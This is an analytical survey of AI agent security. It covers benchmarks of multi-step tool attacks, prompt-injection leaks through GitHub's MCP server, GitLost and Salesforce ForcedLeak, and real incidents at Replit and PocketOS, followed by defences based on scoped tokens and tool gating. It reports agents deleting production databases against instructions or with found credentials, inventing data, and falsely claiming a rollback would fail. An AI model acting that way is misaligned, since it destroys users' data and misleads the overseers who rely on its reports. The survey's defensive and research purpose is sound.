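*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, repeated STAC on current models in a simulated collection of 30 services with 914 tools. STAC produced harm in 6.0% of scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8, 9.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12.4% with GLM-5.2 and 14.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The mean of 10.5% is far below the original 91.2%.

The two studies used different measures, environments and judges, so the ninefold difference between their results doesn't show a ninefold improvement in the models. Jung and colleagues set out to count harm that the user neither requested nor authorized, whereas the original study counted a success when the agent made the harmful call that the attacker wanted. Nobody seems to have run the original 483 cases, with the original scoring, on the newest models.

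Changing the benchmark can lower the measured rate of harmful behavior more than changing the model. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations averaging 14.7 turns, with 22 types of attack that include harmful combinations of actions. Llama-3.3-70B had an unsafe completion rate of 7%, whereas the attack in STAC succeeded against the same model in 94.0% of cases. GPT-4o had a rate of 22% in BLINDSPOT and 94.1% in AgentLAB's chaining test.

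Comparisons within one benchmark are safer, and their results are mixed. In BLINDSPOT, the unsafe rate of OpenAI's models fell from 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 22% for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 4%, but its over-refusal rate (unnecessary refusals) was 17%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Large 3, a recent model, had the highest unsafe rate, at 58%. In AgentLAB, GPT-5.1 did no better against chaining than GPT-4o, and in SCR-Bench's target-finding test, GPT-5.5 did far worse than GPT-5.4. The best current models probably resist these attacks better than the models of 2024, but a newer version is not reliably safer than the one before it.

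An earlier harmless request can also make current models more likely to fail when an attack follows. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, had a simulated customer try to talk a shop's agent into actions that its written policy forbids. The agent failed if it took a forbidden action or did not reach the correct final result, so excessive caution could also count as failure. The mean failure rate across six models was 39%. In a second set of trials, the customer made an unrelated, legitimate request, such as naming a person to collect an order, before starting the attack. The mean rate rose to 56%. For Claude Opus 4.8 it rose from 28% to 42%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 36% to 51%.

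This lends some support to STAC's use of a cooperative history, because here the agent had actually carried out the earlier task. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. For the two models they checked, the failure rate was 57.2% with the legitimate task and 39.9% in conversations of similar length without it. Resending the full policy just before the attack made no difference for the two models they tested this on.

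In tests without the legitimate opening task, two defences examined each call before it changed any data. One applied fixed rules to the call and the database, and the other had a second language model read the whole conversation. They lowered the mean failure rate by 8 and 9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 improved least, with its failure rate falling from 28% to 27% under the fixed rules and 25% under the second model.

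### Harm from ordinary requests

Most of these experiments require someone who wants the agent to do harm. Jung and colleagues' own method starts instead from a harmless request that the agent could complete safely. In their example, a user asks the agent to email the week's report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The agent looks up the contact, finds the report, exports it and emails it. Each call is permitted, but together they send an internal report outside the company.

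To find such cases, a language model lists what each tool requires, what it changes and what harm it could cause. It then draws an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first can supply something the second needs. The system starts from a tool that could do harm, follows the arrows backwards to build a path, and writes a user request and a starting situation to fit that path. If the agent does harm, the system tries variants with other tools. If a step blocks the agent, the system revises the earlier steps. Each arrow links only two tools, so the system has to supply any other requirements when it writes the scenario.

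In one run of 250 scenarios per model, the agents did harm in 7.6% of scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% with GLM-5.2, a mean of 19.2%. The paths covered an average of 41.5% of the 914 tools, compared with 13.9% for STAC. The team inspected all 192 harmful runs by hand and found no sign that the system had merely exploited the judges. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools' replies, which may have affected its own score.

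These percentages do not measure how often agents cause harm by accident. The system searched for situations that would go wrong, and the causes it could build into a scenario include planted instructions and tampered software as well as poor planning, so some of the harm may still involve an attacker other than the user. SCR-Bench's neutrally worded requests are closer to ordinary use because they did not direct the agent towards harm, but the researchers had still chosen pairs of skills that could do damage together. Estimating an accident rate would require a representative sample of real tasks, including the many in which nothing goes wrong.

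## Case reports of leaks and deletions through permitted endpoints

Case reports from real products can't supply such a sample either, but they involve real credentials, real vendors and sometimes a customer's own data. In three of the cases below, security researchers showed that data could leak. In the other two, agents deleted data while people were using them for ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

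### GitHub's MCP server, May 2025

A demonstration by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, prompted Willison's remark on GitHub's official server. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). A user connects Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to the server with a token that covers both public and private repositories. The token lets the agent read files, read issues (the bug reports and requests that people post on a repository), and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository's contents. Coding assistants do all of this routinely. The attacker needs only the right to post an issue on a public repository, which every GitHub user has.

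The researchers set up a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private ones containing personal information. They posted an issue on the public one that looked like a suggestion to give the game's author more recognition. Then they asked the agent, which ran Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, read the private repositories, and opened a pull request on the public one that included what it had found. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and their salary. The user was a demonstration account, so no real person was affected.

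Nothing interrupted the sequence. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who read the prompts would have had two reasonable chances to stop the leak, first when the agent tried to open a private repository although the question was about a public one, and again when it tried to create a pull request whose text contained the private details.

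The researchers argue that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no flaw. They recommend giving the agent access to fewer repositories, or allowing it only one repository per session. They also claim that the weakness affects any agent that uses the server, whichever model the agent runs on. That seems right about what the token permits but too strong about whether an attack will succeed, since they report a trial with only one model. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a similar attack in every trial.

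### GitLost, July 2026

GitHub's own agent product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, had more protection but leaked in much the same way. It lets a team describe a task in plain English, which an agent then carries out whenever a chosen event occurs, such as somebody posting an issue. mcp.directory's *GitLost* explains that the agent reads GitHub through the same official MCP server, here with a read-only token. A separate gateway holds the credentials, so the agent cannot see them. The agent also cannot write to GitHub directly. It proposes a comment or other change, a program scans the proposal for signs of an attack, and a separate job then posts it.

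*GitLost* (Levi) describes Noma Security's test of an agent workflow that replied to issues. When somebody was assigned to an issue, the agent read the issue's title and text and could post one comment. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers posted an issue that looked like a note from a sales executive with a few routine questions, one of which asked for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public reply.

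The leaked file contained only a title and a short description of a test repository. The same route would have worked for any file the credential could read, so the size of this leak is a poor measure of the blast radius.

Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this leak, but that a small change of wording made the model answer the question instead of refusing it. mcp.directory attributes the failure to the program that scans proposed comments, whereas Levi describes it as a change in the model's behaviour, so it isn't clear which layer should have caught the request. Levi found the wording by trying variations repeatedly and doesn't say how many failed. The missing number matters less than it would for most software, because an attacker can also try repeatedly. If an attack works once in 25 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20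 posted issues succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

Critics objected that the researchers had created the problem themselves. According to mcp.directory, the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. Access to the private repository came from a broader token that the researchers had added, although GitHub's documentation advises users to grant access to as few repositories as possible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) likewise calls the workflow misconfigured. The researchers' defence is that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests. mcp.directory guesses, plausibly, that some real organizations have made the same choice because one token for the whole organization is more convenient than one for each repository. Levi's claim that an attacker only had to post an issue and wait also depends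 on the organization assigning new issues automatically. In the demonstration, according to mcp.directory, the researchers assigned the issue themselves.

A commenter quoted by mcp.directory makes the more useful objection that an agent answering a stranger's issue is in effect working for the stranger, so it should have only the stranger's permissions. That would keep it from becoming a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

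GitHub's advice to new users shows how a risk rating for a single endpoint can mislead. @IT's *GitHub、IssueやPull Requestの処理を自動化する「GitHub Agentic Workflows」テクニカルプレビュー公開* (2026) reports that GitHub recommended starting with low-risk outputs, such as comments, drafts and reports, and enabling pull requests later. A comment poses less risk to the code than a pull request, but a public comment can leak data just as effectively, and it was the only output that the workflow in GitLost had.

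GitHub did not change its code in response at the time. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma had proposed a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added it. GitHub made the product generally available on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, describes new isolated environments intended to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories, and an option to require human review before any job that writes. Rojas does not link these features to GitLost or report that they were tested against it. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs, so they depend on how each team configures its workflow.

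### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025

Noma had demonstrated an earlier leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affects organizations that use Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns public web form entries into sales leads.

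Here, too, each operation was permitted. Any visitor could fill in the form, employees could ask the agent about a lead, and the agent could look up customer records to answer them. Its output could also reach web addresses on an approved list. According to SQ Magazine, an attacker hides instructions in the form, and they remain in the lead's record until an employee asks the agent about it. The agent then follows them and sends customer data to an address the attacker controls. The attacker doesn't have to be connected at the time or know which employee will open the lead.

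The approved list still included a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled because its registration had expired. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, names two other weaknesses that the attack needed: poor checks on what entered the agent's context and a model that followed instructions too readily.

According to SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise*, the data at risk included email addresses, information about pending sales, and historical records. Reports differ on whether anyone used the flaw. SQ Magazine's summary refers to attackers exploiting the expired domain, but The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describe only what attackers could have done. SQ Magazine is probably describing the demonstration.

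Salesforce secured the expired domain again and, as a spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, released patches that prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Salesforce could make this fix because few customers need an agent that can contact arbitrary websites. GitHub had a harder problem because the workflow in GitLost was meant to post public replies. The Salesforce patches should work even when the model follows planted instructions, as long as the list of trusted addresses is accurate and the agent can't send data out another way, such as by email.

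### Replit's agent and the production database, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with the coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its users' applications. The agent deleted the contents of the application's live database during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing.

The agent had permission to change that database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". The harm therefore came more from combining development and production environments than from combining calls. Developers often clear and rebuild test databases, and an agent that does so may be helping. At Replit, an agent doing development work could send the same kind of command to the live database.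 The instruction to leave everything alone was only text in the conversation, so it did not limit the agent's permissions.

The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, after Lemkin had told it eleven times not to touch the live system. Nothing stopped the deletion before it finished. The newsletter also reports that the agent invented about 4,000 user accounts.

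Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. The agent's answer contradicted its own vendor's instructions, since a rollback includes database changes according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so recovery can depend on the user checking with somebody other than the agent.

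Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. According to Fortune, it also improved its rollback systems and started work on a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. NDTV reports that Masad promised to refund Lemkin and investigate the cause. Separating the databases is the most important change because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

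### PocketOS and the Railway token, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The most detailed accounts come from the company's founder and from Railway, its cloud host. They disagree about who was to blame and about some technical points, but agree on the main facts.

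*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is an account by Crane, the founder of the affected company. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to call Railway's `volumeDelete` endpoint. The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

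A reviewer would have rated deleting a volume as high-risk, but the steps that led to it were underrated. A coding agent has to read files and run commands, and these abilities give it control of a cloud account only if one of the files contains a token. A closure computed for this agent would have missed the deletion unless somebody had known about the token and written a rule for it.

#### What the token permitted

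Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token effectively has full control. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace (a team's shared area) or one project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, the widest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to a token with too much access.

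Crane was evidently wrong that every token has full control, but Railway's reply does not fully answer his complaint. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit where a program may act. Only a fourth option, a login system for third-party applications, comes with permissions for particular actions. A token for one project would have protected Crane's other projects, but going by Abdelwahab's description, a token meant for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's volume.

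#### Confirmation and backups

The deletion needed no confirmation. A volume deleted in Railway's dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, but an API call removed it immediately. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out their requests without further prompts. Railway had therefore protected the same operation differently depending on whether it expected a person or a script to request it. The agent used the route meant for scripts, although no programmer had decided beforehand to delete the volume.

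The 48-hour window would probably have made this a minor incident, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have stayed open until Sunday.

The parties also describe the backups differently. Crane writes that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and he quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from its documentation. His most recent usable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The API call deleted the backup entries along with the volume, which in his words made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface. These accounts are compatible because the backups the customer could see disappeared with the data, and neither the customer nor the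 agent could see the ones that survived.

#### Recovery and changes

When Crane wrote his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He had restored the old backup and was rebuilding three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On the Saturday morning, rental offices had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Some newer PocketOS clients were still paying through its payment processor but had no account in the restored database.

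Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Many early articles describe the data as lost because they rely on Crane's first account. The deletion still caused disruption on Saturday, and bookings had to be rebuilt by hand.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's access level clearer. The delay makes a deletion much easier to reverse, but it doesn't reduce the number of systems a token can reach. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can access. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so he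 goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

#### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and presents its answer as a written confession. According to the answer, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The answer also listed the rules the agent had broken. The explanation is plausible, and Abdelwahab also thinks the agent misunderstood what it was deleting. But a model writes such an answer afterwards, from the conversation and the question, so the answer may not reflect what produced the earlier call, and logs of the calls are better evidence. In much the same situation, the agent at Replit gave a confident but false answer about rollbacks.

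The rule that the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a version control program, unless the user requested them. The agent deleted the volume through a request to a cloud host, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, though the rule's purpose was clear enough. An architect who writes such rules has to anticipate every route to a harmful result, whereas a token without permission to delete would have blocked this call regardless of why the agent made it.

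### Reach, volume and reversibility

The table compares the harm that each case caused or demonstrated with the harm that the same access allowed.

| Case | Reach | Volume | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server (demonstration) | Every repository the user's token covered | Personal details and a project name from a test account | None after publication |
| GitLost (demonstration) | Every repository the workflow's token covered | One short test file | None after publication |
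| ForcedLeak (demonstration) | Customer records available to the agent | No count reported | None once the data had left |
| Replit (real loss) | One live database | About 2,400 records | Rollback restored the data |
| PocketOS (real loss) | One volume and its backups, with a token for the whole account | The whole production database | Railway restored the data, but a day's disruption remained |

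In every case, what the agent could reach depended on its credentials and environment, and had little to do with the size of its task. A question about a public repository exposed private ones, and a fault in a test environment led to the loss of production data. In at least two cases, the harm was well below what the access allowed. The researchers in GitLost asked for only one of the files the workflow could read, and PocketOS lost one volume although the token covered every workspace in the account.

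The amount of damage hardly depended on how fast the agents made calls. In the PocketOS case, one call caused the entire loss, so a limit of one call a minute would have made no difference. Nor would such a limit prevent a leak when a single public comment contains a password.

The leaks and the deletions differ most in how reversible they are. Both deletions looked catastrophic at first, but both customers recovered their data from copies the agent had not destroyed, although PocketOS had no recent backup that it could restore itself. After a leak, people can replace an exposed password but not a salary figure or a customer's purchase history.

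### How such cases become public

Case reports don't show how often agents fail, because they cover only the failures. Rojas notes that GitHub has published no adoption figures for Agentic Workflows since its general release, so even a complete list of leaks would not give the risk per workflow. Crane lists several earlier deletions by Cursor's agent and calls them a pattern. That is a fair warning, but a popular tool with a low failure rate would also accumulate such a list.

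The deletions became public because the people affected were angry and had an audience. Lemkin and Crane both posted on X within days, and both vendors' chief executives learned of the deletions there. A company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to announce that its agent deleted a database, and its contracts or customers may discourage it from doing so. AI developers have had failures too. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached an outside company's systems without authorization, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

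Real leaks are even harder to observe than deletions. A deletion interrupts somebody's work, but an agent that sends a file to the wrong place may complete its task normally, and the logs contain only calls that the token permitted. None of these three demonstrations involved a confirmed theft, but that is weak evidence that attackers have not used such methods. The theft of Drift's tokens showed that attackers want the same kind of data and will use valid access to get it.

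Commercial interests affect which cases receive attention and how serious they sound. Invariant and Noma both sell protection against the attacks they publish, and both call their findings critical. Invariant's page recommends its own scanner and policy tool. The vendors whose products failed have interests too, and Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion also introduces its newer products. Outsiders can still check the demonstrations, because Noma left the GitLost issue and the workflow's logs online and Invariant published the full record of its agent's calls. Many press articles repeat the discoverer's report, so heavy coverage is weaker confirmation than it seems. Expert Insights, for example, received Noma's research before publication.

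Incident registers can preserve early mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a summary written by an AI system. The entry, dated 19 July, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had posted the day before that the rollback had worked. Anyone who used the register to count irreversible losses would wrongly include this one.

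## Limits on credentials, tools and endpoints

In all five cases, the agent's credentials and environment determined what it could reach, so an architect can bound the damage by narrowing them. Such a limit works whether the model misreads a request, follows planted text or guesses wrong, because a program other than the model enforces it. Architects can limit the token, the list of tools or the endpoints, though each limit also blocks some useful work.

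### A token for one task

Suppose Priya, who handles complaints at a shop, tells an agent to refund order 1843. A standing integration would use a token that can refund any order and stays valid for months. A token made for this task would name the payment service as the only one that should accept it, permit a refund of that order up to its price, and expire after ten minutes. If planted instructions lead the agent to try to refund an attacker's order, the payment service rejects the call.

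Expiry mainly limits how long a stolen credential is useful. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens used them for about ten days. Tokens that expired after ten minutes would have prevented this, unless the attackers could also renew them. Many programs hold a second credential, called a refresh token, to do that. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires authorization servers, which issue tokens, to replace a refresh token after each use if the client cannot store a secret securely. The old token then stops working, so an attempt to reuse it suggests that somebody has stolen it. Expiry does little to restrain the agent itself, which can do damage before even a short-lived token expires, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

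The token should also identify both Priya and the agent. If it names only Priya, the payment service can't distinguish her own refunds from the agent's or set a lower limit for the agent. If it names only the agent, the service can't check whether Priya may make refunds, and the agent becomes a confused deputy for anybody who can send it a request. OAuth has an extension for this, called token exchange. The program that runs the agent presents Priya's token to the authorization server and receives a new one, which names her as the person the call is for and the agent as the party making it. The authorization server can narrow the permissions at the same time, ideally to

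permissions in the token = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The last term is the hardest to supply. An ordinary OAuth scope is a label such as `files:read`, which usually covers every file the user can open, not just the one a task needs. Railway's project tokens were coarse in a different way, because they limited where a program could act but not what it could do there. A service can define narrower scopes, but a separate scope for every order would be unmanageable. The token therefore has to carry the order number and maximum amount as extra data, and the payment service has to check them.

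### Why a forwarded token widens authority

Many MCP servers pass requests on to an older API. The easiest design forwards the caller's token, but the specification forbids this. Forwarding works only if the API accepts a token issued for the MCP server, either because it doesn't check which service the token was issued for or because the token is valid for both. Suppose the server offers only a tool for reading orders, but the caller's token also allows changing them. Anybody who copies the token from the server's memory or logs can then call the API directly and change orders, so the server's short list of tools no longer limits the damage.

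The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives further reasons for the ban. A caller who goes straight to the API avoids any rate limits and monitoring on the MCP server. The API's logs may show the wrong source for requests, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

The server has to use a separate token for the API, and that token could permit only reading orders. But if the server uses a single token for all its users, the API can't tell them apart, so the server has to check each user's permissions itself.

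A shared identity can also let an attacker reuse a user's consent. *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on MCP servers that present themselves to an outside service as one client, whoever is using them. When a user first approves the server, the outside service stores a cookie in the browser so that it can skip the consent screen next time. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the screen, and the attacker receives a code that can be exchanged for access to the user's account. The user had approved the MCP server but not the attacker's client, so the server must keep its own record of which clients each user has approved.

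### The MCP rules from March 2025 to July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced its first authorization rules in its March 2025 revision, which recommended limited token lifetimes but did not require them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A post on den.dev explains that the rules also assumed each MCP server would issue its own tokens, so developers would have had to write an authorization server, which is hard to get right. The June 2025 revision separated the authorization server from the MCP server, which let companies use an existing login system.

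Since June 2025, clients have also had to name the intended MCP server whenever they request a token. WorkOS (2026), which sells login systems, says this step and the server's matching check are widely omitted, though it gives no count. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental consent, which lets a client start with few scopes and request more when it needs them.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly guards against confusion between authorization servers. A client must check which server sent a response, if the response identifies it, and must not reuse one server's client credentials with another (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts. The changes make it harder for an attacker to obtain a token, but they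 hardly affect what an agent can do with a token it properly holds.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains most of the current rules, and its companion page on security adds those on lifetimes and other APIs.

| Question | Rule in the July 2026 revision | Left to implementers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the server check tokens? | Authorization is optional | Whether to use it |
| Which service accepts the token? | The client must name one MCP server, and that server must reject tokens issued for others | Whether the authorization server can tie a token to one service |
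| How long does it last? | Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens | The actual lifetime |
| What does it permit? | The server should name the scopes an operation needs | Which scopes exist and how narrow they are |
| What does the server use at other APIs? | A separate token, never the caller's | How the server obtains that token and what it permits |

These rules don't cover servers that run as local processes on the user's machine. Under the specification, those servers should take credentials from their environment. Astrix found that most servers using API keys already do this. A static key stored there has an expiry or a narrow scope only if the service that issued it provides them.

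The rules don't tie a token to a task. The core specification's list of underlying standards also omits token exchange, so an implementer who wants a record of both user and agent has to add it. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) listed agent identity among the priorities for future work, which suggests that the maintainers consider the question open.

The scope rules can even widen a token's access over time. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a first request needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only a basic minimum, but *Security Best Practices* describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and the client then requests them all. When a later call needs a scope that the token lacks, the client should request it along with all the scopes it requested before. An agent that gains write access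 to change one file may therefore still be able to change files hours later.

This rule exists because a server may name only the scopes for the current operation, and a new token with just those scopes would interrupt the agent's other work. Authorizing each task separately would stop scopes from accumulating, but the user would face more consent screens. To reduce these interruptions, *Security Best Practices* recommends that servers request commonly combined scopes at once, but it warns that users may reject a request with too many scopes. The guidance leaves this tradeoff to each server, and requesting broader access is usually more convenient.

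### Fewer tools and separate sessions

The host can also limit what the model can request. Cutting the list from 40 tools to eight reduces the possible sequences of five calls from about 102 million to 32,768. Splitting tools between sessions helps too. By the earlier estimate from the public census, ten randomly chosen servers have about a 21% chance of including all three kinds of tool needed for a leak. Dividing them into two sessions of five lowers the chance that either session has all three to about 9%. People don't choose servers at random, so a deliberate split should do better.

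The most useful way to divide access between sessions is by trust. One session could read public issues with a token that covers only public repositories, while another works on private code and never reads text from outsiders. If the first session can pass free text to the second, that text can contain planted instructions, so the transfer needs human review or a strict format. The drawback is that any question that needs both sources requires this extra step.

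A research session with only read tools can't delete anything, but it can still leak data. A tool that fetches web pages sends out the address it requests, and an agent can put private data in that address. A session that must not send data out therefore needs limits on its read tools as well as its write tools.

### A test of risk-aware gating

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a stricter approach in which the tool list changes before every call. Their system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), gives each tool a contract that states what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. For a risky tool, the contract also lists the facts that count as authorization, such as a confirmed recipient. RACG searches for a path of tools from the current state to the user's goal and offers the model only the next tool on that path. It withholds a risky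 tool until the authorization facts hold. If no trusted step can establish them, it requests outside intervention.

RACG chooses the path with the lowest score, where

score = number of calls + λ × total risk

By default, each call adds 1 to a path's score, plus λ times the tool's risk value, which is 0 for low risk, 1 for medium risk and 4 for high risk. The higher λ is, the longer a detour RACG will take to avoid risk. For example, four low-risk calls score 4 and a single high-risk call scores 1 + 4λ, so RACG chooses the four low-risk calls once λ exceeds 0.75.

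The benchmark has 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before it is authorized or when the task doesn't need it. Three planted instructions for each of these 80 tasks give 240 attack trials. In the main test, a simple program replaced the language model and obeyed a planted instruction whenever the tool was available.

| Tools offered | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Attack success | Tasks completed |
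|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 100% |
| All that could run at that point | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% |
| Next step on the shortest path | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 100% |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% | 89% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |

Offering only the next step accounted for most of the reduction in risky tools visible to the agent, and the risk check removed the remaining attacks. With λ at 0.5, RACG failed half of the tasks that needed a risky tool because it never offered that tool. With λ at 2, it completed every task, but Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and contracts themselves, and a setting that works on their tasks may block useful work elsewhere.

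They also ran seven hosted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model made the forbidden call in exactly 25% of trials with the shortest-path filter and in none with RACG, which used about 17% more text tokens. The identical rates are a reason for caution, because other studies have found large differences between models. Iyer and Babu trace the 25% to the 20 of their 80 tasks that they built with a risky shortcut, so every model made the forbidden call whenever it was available. The test forced the model to choose a tool where the interface allowed it, and the filter offered very few tools, so the models may have had little opportunity to refuse. The result confirms that a host can enforce a tool list, but it is weak evidence about how models behave.

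The benchmark also uses a weak standard for authorization. Reading an email counts as confirming the recipient of a reply and as approving the email's deletion. Iyer and Babu classify this step as trusted because it is supposed to set those facts from verified metadata, not from the message's text. But reading an email doesn't show that the user approved deleting it, and it is also the step at which an attacker's text enters the context. RACG would still withhold the deletion tool from an agent whose goal didn't require it. If the user wants a reply, however, the send tool becomes available, and planted text may change what the agent sends or to whom. The paper's guarantee explicitly excludes wrong tool arguments and misuse after authorization. When Iyer and Babu let planted text set the authorization facts, the attack success rate returned to 25%.

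They acknowledge that the tools were simulated, that they did not use an independent benchmark, and that rating tools one at a time misses risks that depend on a sequence. Each benchmark task also came with a formal goal, which a request such as "sort out the Henderson account" does not. In a real product, a person or a model would have to translate the request into a formal goal, and a mistake could lead the system to offer the wrong tool or withhold the right one.

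### What Apollo's architecture settles

An audit by Apollo, which makes software for APIs, shows how much depends on configuration even in a carefully designed server. *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10* (Lawrence, 2026) reviews version 1.17.0 of the company's own server against ten risks and concludes that the architecture alone closes only one, command injection. Every tool is an operation in GraphQL, a query language for APIs, and the server checks the operation's structure and types before running it, so planted text has no route to the computer's command line. The audit is not independent, but it links each claim to public source code, and its conclusion is unflattering to Apollo.

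By default, the server removes every operation that changes data, including ones that developers have written in advance. An administrator can instead allow only the prewritten changes, or let the agent compose any change that fits the API's schema. All three settings take effect at configuration time, so allowing only prewritten changes doesn't mean that a person approves each call. An attacker can still steer the agent into a permitted operation, so Lawrence describes the fixed set of operations as a bound on the blast radius rather than a defence against the attack.

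By default, the server runs as a local process and doesn't check tokens in that mode. When it runs over the web with authentication turned on, any token with the scopes on a single server-wide list can call every tool, unless administrators set narrower requirements for individual operations. They have to maintain these requirements by hand, so if someone adds an operation and forgets to set one, only the server-wide list protects it.

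When authentication is on, the server also forwards the caller's token to the API by default, which the MCP specification forbids. An administrator can turn forwarding off, but the API then can't identify the caller, because the server doesn't support token exchange yet. Lawrence recommends turning it off where the API doesn't need the caller's identity or a narrow service credential is enough. In other cases, a company has to choose between forwarding a token that is too broad and leaving the API unable to apply each user's permissions.

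A good configuration can become outdated because the server can load tools from an online collection. Edits to that collection take effect within a minute, without approval or comparison with the reviewed version. Lawrence advises administrators to compare the live tool list with the last approved copy whenever the list's source changes.

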